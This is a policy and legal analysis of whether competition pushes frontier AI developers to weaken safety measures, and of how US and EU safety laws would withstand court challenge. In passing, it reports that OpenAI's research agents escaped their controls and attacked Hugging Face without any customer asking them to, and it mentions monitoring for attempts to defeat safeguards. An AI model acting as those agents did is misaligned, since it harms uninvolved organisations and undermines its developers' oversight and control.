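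Suppose two companies each have a model that could help design a weapon, and thieves need only one of them. The thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a poorly protected model and a 1% chance of stealing a well protected one, and they attack whichever is easier. If only one company improves its security, the chance of a theft stays at 10%, so its spending achieves nothing until the other company follows and the chance falls to 1%. This is a good argument for a common minimum, but a legislature couldn't use it as evidence of undercutting, because it holds even if the companies never compete for a customer.

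Outside experts also worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. In a scenario with practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or less, while five other risks stayed above 10%.

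The category covers races between states as well as between companies. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Many of the paper's authors also sat on the panel, and the authors include Trout and Han, whose work on competition and AI races appeared earlier. The survey may therefore partly repeat the theory instead of testing it.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

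A written rule is firmer evidence than an interview because it is dated and binds the company until the company changes it. OpenAI says in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it could adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model that has dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable protections.

OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. It attached the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

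Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. If OpenAI requires 90 and a rival releases a comparable model at 40, the clause might let OpenAI go down to 41, as long as the overall risk hardly changed. A legal minimum of 70 would raise the rival to 70 and keep OpenAI above it. The clause can therefore make one company's weak safeguards matter to the whole industry. However, OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a careless release elsewhere limits how much its own safeguards can reduce risk, much as in the example of the two stolen models. It doesn't mention lost customers.

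Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, though OpenAI must at least acknowledge publicly any use of it. Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because its internal Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' models, and the public evidence of their safeguards, when it judges whether a release is safe enough. The framework does not require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge that judgment.

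In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach that level, but still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

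OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet its duties under Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, the company says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough, though OpenAI still decides what is acceptable. The framework has no clause about rivals, so it doesn't list a rival's careless release as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

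Anthropic's rules about rivals mostly raise its standards. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make that argument and it can't yet match their protections. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch up but won't necessarily wait.

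None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation the undercutting argument describes. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but this leaves the choice with Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety commitments already depended on its rivals before 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Many readers had thought the old promise was firmer than it was.

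Version 3.0 did create a source of evidence that could be more useful to investigators than interviews about racing. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If that reasoning plays a major role in a report, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

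### Reported cuts in testing and safeguards

A company can adopt a clause that permits weaker safeguards without weakening any. The clearest documented reductions are in companies' own safety requirements. Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework required it to test new models' ability to persuade. According to Fortune, the new version replaces mandatory tests for spreading disinformation with voluntary consideration. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological dangers from the categories it formally tracks to a list of research subjects.

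OpenAI gave reasons for both changes. It said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that rules on how people use its products could address part of the problem. It also said that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified and that the materials are hard to get. OpenAI did not mention competitors in either explanation. The clause about rivals appeared in the same document, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI dropped the tests.

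In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its rule requiring a full assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model, extending the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. A company might give this explanation whether it was responding to competitive pressure or fixing a bad schedule.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. This evidence is second-hand, and shorter reviews aren't necessarily weaker. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, with slower expert studies where its advisory group wants more evidence. If software now does in a week what took people three months, the public is no worse off. To tell whether safety suffered, an investigator would need to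 know which planned tests the company never ran.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contains what may be the most revealing comparison, between the company's recommendations for the whole industry and its plans as a single company. For AI that could help a moderately funded team with expert support build chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends security good enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers about the threat.

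The gap between those two columns is roughly what Anthropic will do only if others do it too. The gap overstates the effect of competition, because some of the recommended security may be beyond what any single company can achieve. It also compares a recommendation with a plan, so it doesn't show that Anthropic removed an existing protection.

Outsiders also mostly compare documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Meta and xAI. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, criticizes Google DeepMind for promising to involve outside experts only "as needed", without saying when or with what information, whereas Anthropic has said when it will seek outside review. Such differences show where a company's commitments let it do less, but not that it has done less or won business by doing so.

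A proven breach of a published framework would be stronger evidence, because the framework records what the company promised. But if a company has more than one framework, an investigator would have to know which one applies. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one required by California's law, so a departure from the older *Preparedness Framework* may not break that law. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single document. Even a clear breach might not reveal why the developer committed it, because a prosecutor could win by showing that the developer skipped a promised test, without asking whether it did so because a competitor was about to launch.

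### What a delay costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A two-week delay could therefore use up more than a quarter of a typical lead. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which is longer than a typical lead.

The same figures can make delay look less damaging. A company that will probably lose its lead within two months has less to protect, and one that falls behind can expect another chance soon. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which the winner takes everything, unlike a market where the lead changes 17 times in 28 months. A lead in capability is also different from a lead in sales, since customers may stay with a supplier whose model is slightly behind.

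A legislature would want to distinguish what a developer loses when all developers delay their releases from what it loses when it alone delays. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $20 million a week while it is the best available, and $5 million a week after a rival overtakes it. The rival will do so seven weeks after the planned release.

| | Weeks in the lead | Extra revenue over 52 weeks |
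|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 7 | $365 million |
| The company waits two weeks and the rival doesn't | 5 | $325 million |
| Both wait two weeks | 7 | $355 million |

Suppose delaying a release costs a developer $40 million if it acts alone, but only $10 million if a common rule makes its rival wait too. The other $30 million comes from competition. If that competitive loss were close to zero, developers could afford to be careful without a law, and the undercutting argument would fail for this kind of delay. The real figure depends on sales and release plans that companies normally keep secret.

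OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so monitoring $50 million worth of computing would add about $10 million in costs.

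That is a substantial saving for a rival that doesn't monitor, though the percentage applies only to the activity OpenAI monitors and varies by task. The cost of monitoring also grows with use, while the cost of testing a model before release is fixed, so losing customers to new competitors wouldn't raise the monitoring cost per customer as it would the testing cost.

OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", without giving a figure. Anthropic reported introducing its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at "reasonable costs", but that work was different. Anthropic had mainly added filters and protected its models against theft, while OpenAI was rebuilding research systems after its own agents had escaped.

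### Why two companies slowed down

Competition does not always overwhelm caution. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let some of this work resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

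In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of the first one. It had hoped for this "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's precautions. But publishing a framework costs far less than obeying it, since obeying it may require halting a training run, which is expensive.

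No law ordered these pauses. Revenue rose at both companies during the year, according to press reports, though it might have grown faster without the pauses. The payoff example, in which a firm gains by skipping safety whatever its rival does, therefore can't describe every choice these developers face. People in the staged race also chose the unsafe option more often than not, but they had no customers or reputation to lose and no regulators to answer to.

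OpenAI may have been protecting itself when it isolated research networks and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, because these measures guard its own systems as well as other people's. A company has reason to take such precautions without a law, so they are poor evidence that a developer would pay for measures that protect only others.

Customer pressure may have mattered too. A business that lets an AI agent into its computers has good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents have broken into another company, so safety helps to win customers, as in Tsoy's model. The business has much less reason to care whether the AI model could teach somebody else to make a weapon. Customer pressure might therefore explain the response to a break-in, but it does not guarantee caution about biological risks.

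Liability could have had a similar effect, because Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with the means to hire lawyers. OpenAI had also said, in the framework it wrote for California and the EU, that it wouldn't deploy a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. It may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly to keep to a document that regulators could read. If so, the episode is evidence that legal duties work, as well as that companies can be careful without an order to stop.

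Concern for its reputation may also have motivated OpenAI. Axios noted that the company announced its changes while it and other developers were under growing scrutiny because models had escaped their controls. A public pause after a public accident may reassure customers, investors and legislators, so it is hard to tell whose reaction the company feared most. Managers may also simply have thought the danger was serious.

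### Records that would separate the causes

The best evidence would come from how developers respond to a rival's unexpected launch. Suppose a company plans 50 safety tests over 30 days, and a competitor launches without warning on day 12. If the company then releases its model on day 20 with 15 tests unfinished, competition is the most likely reason. But the early release may be unrelated to the rival's launch if automated tests simply finished ahead of schedule.

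One case could mislead, so an investigator should compare many. Suppose developers complete 95% of their planned safety tests when no rival launches during the testing period and 70% when one does. That gap would be strong evidence that rival launches lead developers to cut testing, provided the launches were surprises. If companies all hurry to release before the same industry conference, they will complete fewer tests when rivals launch even if none is reacting to another. The investigator would also need to count the problems that remained unsolved at release, since a company can finish every test and ignore the results.

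The investigator could measure the effect of customers by looking at contracts and lost bids. If buyers demanded better controls after the attack on Hugging Face, or left OpenAI because of it, the pause may have been good business. If buyers instead moved to whichever developer released first, the records would support the undercutting argument and supply the missing figure for what a developer loses by waiting while others release.

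Accidents that never became public would help show whether concern for reputation drives a company's safety decisions. A company worried mainly about its image should respond more strongly to an escape that reaches the newspapers than to an equally dangerous one it discovers privately. A company worried mainly about lawsuits should respond more strongly when there is an identifiable victim. If managers respond equally in all these cases but cut corners whenever a rival is close, competition is the better explanation for the cuts.

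Some of these records already exist. OpenAI says it documents the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, the group's decisions and the reasons for them. Anthropic must record in its risk reports any important departures from the safeguards it described earlier. Legislators could ask for these files together with release schedules and sales data. Outside evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, could also note when a company drops a planned test and what its managers knew about rivals that day.

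## How frontier AI safety laws would fare under these tests

Legislators can pass a frontier AI safety law before they obtain any of those records. A government could defend it in an American court by citing the danger the models pose, without mentioning competition, and legislators have mostly written their laws that way so far. The undercutting argument would matter to a judge only if the government relied on it. The proof the government would then need depends on who made the law and whether it compels companies to speak.

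### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the leading federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, on 23 July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a licensed verification organisation.

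The annual auditor reports whether the company followed its own framework. The verification organisation judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its risk of catastrophe. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework, so verification would do more to prevent undercutting. The bill also directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be.

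Developers would choose their auditor and their verification organisation, much as drivers choose the garage that tests their car. The bill tries to prevent the leniency that followed among garages. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A verification organisation can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

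Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a developer that was the only one to wait two weeks lost $40 million. If it instead released the model immediately and violated one duty for those two weeks, the fine would be at most $14 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which might deter a developer in a close race more than the fine would.

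The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill has no findings section and doesn't cite competition between developers as a reason for the duties it imposes, though it calls for a yearly study of competition among verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) said the bill would set a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of rules. That reason concerns the cost of complying with different states' laws, which careful and careless developers can both complain about.

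Congress wouldn't have to add anything to pass the lenient test from the coal-mining cases. Training and selling AI models is economic activity, and the bill covers only companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce. A rational legislator could expect audits and incident reports to reduce the danger. A company that uses a model only internally is still in business, and that use can affect other firms. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. These facts answer an objection that a challenger might raise, that Congress can't regulate models used only internally.

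### A floor or a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it arguable whether the ban covers existing laws, but Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

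Congress may override state law, but it can't order states not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because the law regulated the states rather than anyone who took bets. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend than a bare moratorium on state AI laws would be, because it gives developers federal duties and limits what states may add to them.

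The undercutting argument supports making every developer meet a national minimum, but not barring Illinois from requiring more. If Illinois demands a stricter audit from every developer that sells there, none of them can win Illinois customers by skipping it. Anyone who wants to remove the stricter state rule has to argue from the cost of complying with different state rules instead.

Trahan now seems to favour a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline of a new version that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewrite would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

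The bill was still far from becoming law in early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Findings that Congress could defend

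Congress could still add the undercutting argument by writing findings like those in the coal law. The table gives draft findings and the public evidence for each.

| Draft finding | Support |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers sell access to the same models throughout the country. | Strong. |
| These models can harm people who neither build nor buy them. | Strong for cyberattacks, because of the attack on Hugging Face. Mass deaths remain a forecast. |
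| Safety measures cost developers money and time that a careless rival saves. | Moderate. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs is substantial, but it is the company's own figure. |
| Customers often can't see these measures or won't pay to protect strangers. | Plausible, though customers have good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into other companies. |
| Careful developers lose trade to careless ones. | Weak. No public sales records show it. |
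| Competition leads developers to weaken their safeguards. | Limited. Developers have written rules that let their safeguards depend on rivals, but nobody has traced a particular cut to a rival's launch. |
| Fear of losing developers stops states from adopting adequate standards. | Weak. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety laws. |

The first two findings would be enough to uphold a federal standard. The next four describe the undercutting argument, and a careful drafter would word the two about lost trade and weaker safeguards as risks. Congress can reasonably predict that developers may lose trade by delaying a release, but it can't yet support a finding that they have. An American court would probably accept either wording.

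The last finding is closest to the one in the coal law, and the recent history of state AI bills gives it little support. When Utah considered a frontier safety bill in 2026, the pressure against it came from Washington rather than from a neighbouring state with laxer rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

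A better example might be SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after opponents warned that it would drive developers away. But his main stated objection was that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. As with Engel's survey of state officials, it is hard to tell how much the fear of losing business influenced the decision.

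### Anthropic's draft and other federal proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will demand the least. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

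By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and capable of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could act alone. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers could pay their evaluators directly if the fee didn't depend on the result.

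Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June the company had said that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls this a contradiction, though Anthropic could answer that its draft is such a regime. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Some safety advocates were angrier and said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

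The draft would be as constitutionally secure under the Commerce Clause as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said publicly in February that careful developers face a collective action problem. That statement is some of the best material for findings about competition, though a court would not need it to uphold the bill.

Other proposals differ mainly in what they would do to state law. OpenAI's June blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard, an approach that Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares two earlier drafts. The Great American AI Act, from which Obernolte and Trahan later took the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would displace state laws only where they conflict with it.

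In October the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks from AI. On the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The liability bill would reduce what a company gains by skipping safety, but less so for disasters whose damages would exceed what the company could pay.

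### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer above the law's size threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far it used outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can't punish employees who warn of serious dangers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

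New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory outside audits. The reporting deadlines don't conflict, because a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's.

California's legislature came close to the undercutting argument in its findings. It said that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It didn't say that developers that reported better were losing business. Anthropic came closer to saying so when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. It argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create a level playing field.

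When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she said it built on California's and created a common benchmark for leading technology states. This is an argument for consistency, not an argument that careless developers were taking customers from careful ones. In Illinois too, a lawyer defending the statute would do best to start with the danger to residents. All three laws target catastrophic risk, which gives each state a reason to regulate even if careful developers lose no sales to careless ones.

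A state would take a needless risk if it listed equalising costs among the reasons for its safety law. Suppose California's legislature had said that developers in the state spend $10 million a year on safety reports and that developers elsewhere should have to spend as much before selling to Californians. The law would then resemble New York's Depression-era milk law, which cancelled the advantage that Vermont's farmers had over New York's. The statement would be especially awkward for California because most of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters there. None of them are based in New York or Illinois, so a judge would find it harder to treat those states' laws as favours to local firms.

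SB 53 treats developers the same wherever they are based. If anything, its heaviest burden falls on Californian companies, which have considerable influence in their own legislature. A developer from another state that sells its models in California would have trouble distinguishing the law from the pork rule that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. A developer that neither sold nor worked in California would have a better case against the law.

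A challenger could still argue that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit. That burden is modest for companies that already do most of what the law requires, and CSIS found that the state proposals that became law mostly mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. Illinois's audit requirement is the most vulnerable because it costs more and there is little evidence of how well such audits reduce risk. But the state doesn't have to prove that an audit will prevent a disaster. The pork producers also lost their case even though most of the justices thought the burden might be substantial.

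### The executive order and the lawsuits

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, it also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that burdened interstate commerce, raised constitutional concerns or distorted "truthful outputs" from AI. The task force started work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list had stalled.

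The order can't override a state law by itself, because it is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not part of the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws will require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

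Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that FTC commissioners voted on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, says the agency has no such authority. Even if the FTC's theory worked for Colorado's law, it would fit frontier safety laws poorly, because a developer that refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus is withholding an answer rather than giving a false one.

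Colorado's 2024 law mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters, and didn't single out frontier developers. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The suits may have helped weaken the law, but they set no precedent for the frontier statutes. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling that settled whether states may regulate frontier safety.

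The lax-jurisdiction claim is about states that weaken rules to keep businesses from leaving. Colorado's retreat doesn't fit that claim, though someone defending the undercutting argument might see it as a race to the bottom, because a state that changes its law when the federal government sues is responding to a different pressure. A national standard would remove that pressure only if the federal government were willing to pass one.

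### When a duty to publish affects free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. A state can order a roofer to put up a scaffold without raising a free speech question, but if it orders her to publish an essay on whether the scaffold is adequate, she can argue that it is unconstitutionally compelling her speech. Frontier safety laws rely heavily on published reports, so the First Amendment is probably a greater danger to them than the dormant Commerce Clause.

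Courts are lenient toward laws that require a business to give customers plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this because the information was factual and uncontroversial and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. Several appeals courts have since applied this test to disclosures with other aims, including health and safety.

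The Court showed the limits of that leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed centres that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was factual, but it concerned a controversial service that the centres didn't provide. The Court said the law was probably unconstitutional, but added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

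Two later decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, involved laws more like SB 53. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Because the reports forced companies to state opinions on contested subjects, the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the narrowest means of serving it. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk.

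A developer challenging SB 53 would compare the risk reports that the law requires with these. A report can include facts about a product, such as "We ran 200 tests and the model completed 30," and opinions on questions that experts dispute, such as "We consider the remaining risk of catastrophe acceptable." California could reply that its law addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't require companies to judge anyone's political speech. This is a good distinction, but it might not cover every sentence that a developer has to write.

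An early ruling on another AI law favoured the state. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. These summaries are mostly factual, however, so the ruling gives less support to requirements that developers publish their opinions about catastrophic risk.

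Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring companies to publish their test methods and results, while letting them send more sensitive judgments to a regulator in confidence. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit was much less troubled by an investor's duty to report its holdings when only the regulator would see them. But customers, competitors and the public couldn't use confidential judgments to check whether a developer had weakened its safeguards.

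If a court applies strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would clearly count as a compelling interest, but making developers pay similar costs almost certainly would not. The state would also need to show why it couldn't use a less intrusive method, such as running tests itself or publishing its own warnings.

### Fair competition in the Turner cases

The Supreme Court has accepted fair competition as a reason for a law that affects speech. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared the companies would otherwise drop the stations to capture their advertising, which could put free television out of business. The cable companies objected that the law interfered with their choice of programmes.

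In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court treated the cable companies as speakers but thought the law regulated them because they controlled the cable, not because of what they said. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted fair competition as one of three such interests and said the government's interest in removing restraints on it is "always substantial", even when the regulated companies are engaged in protected speech.

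A legislator defending a safety standard could therefore mention fair competition without damaging the case. But Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, said the government had to show that the harms were real and that the law would reduce them. The Court sent the case back because the record didn't establish how much danger the broadcasters were in, and the parties spent 18 months gathering evidence.

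The evidence was much stronger than anything now public about frontier developers. In a 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission, 280 of 912 stations said that cable companies had dropped them or refused to carry them. The Court accepted preventing unfair competition as a legitimate interest in 1994. When the case returned in 1997, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four, but only four justices relied on that interest. Justice Breyer, who cast the fifth vote, declined to rely on it and thought preserving free television was reason enough.

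*Turner* also involved a different kind of competition. A cable company controlled the wire into a customer's home and could shut out a broadcaster that the customer wanted to watch, whereas an AI developer that skips tests does not stop customers from choosing a more careful rival. To use *Turner*, a government would need to persuade the court that undercutting rivals is also a restraint on fair competition. It could cite *Darby*, in which the Court accepted Congress's view that competition from goods made by underpaid workers was unfair, but that case did not involve speech.

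*Turner* would be most useful for defending a rule on how developers test or release models, if a court found that the rule affected protected speech at all. For example, a developer might argue that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act silences the model's users. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the app affected free speech, but upheld it under intermediate scrutiny because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. A rule on what a safety report must contain is harder to defend this way, because it depends on the content of the company's speech.

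### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must test their models, including by simulating attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

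The Act rests mainly on Article 114, so the EU has to show that the Act helps the internal market. The preamble says that some member states had already considered their own AI rules and that diverging rules could fragment the market. This is an argument about obstacles to trade. If France banned the release of models that hadn't undergone a particular test and Germany didn't, a developer couldn't offer the same model in both countries on the same terms. The Court of Justice has accepted predictions of such divergence before, including in a case about mobile phone charges. When a law removes obstacles to trade, the Court doesn't also require an appreciable distortion of competition.

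Something similar had happened in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data and OpenAI withdrew the service there. But the authority was enforcing the EU's own privacy law, so the episode shows that national decisions can interrupt an AI service, not that states were passing different safety laws. A challenger could also point out that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves. Those governments seem unlikely to have been about to pass conflicting laws of their own.

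The EU's defenders could answer that other states might have legislated, and that the rules for models support the rest of the Act because firms across Europe build products on those models. The Commission's original assessment is less useful to them because it accompanied the 2021 proposal, which had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. However, in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), the Court held that legislators may rely on other information if they have enough of it.

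Unequal safety costs would be a weaker basis for EU legislation, because the distortion of competition has to come from differences between national laws. If one French developer spends €20 million on tests and another spends nothing, the difference comes from their own choices. A German developer would have a much better complaint if German law required it to spend the €20 million and French law didn't require the same of its rivals, though the EU would still need to show that the effect was appreciable.

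The Act's preamble applies the undercutting argument once, to copyright. It says that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. Elsewhere it says that the same rules should apply to providers inside and outside the EU, partly to ensure a level playing field. These passages help explain why the Act covers foreign developers, but a reference to fairness in a preamble can't replace the legal basis that Article 114 requires.

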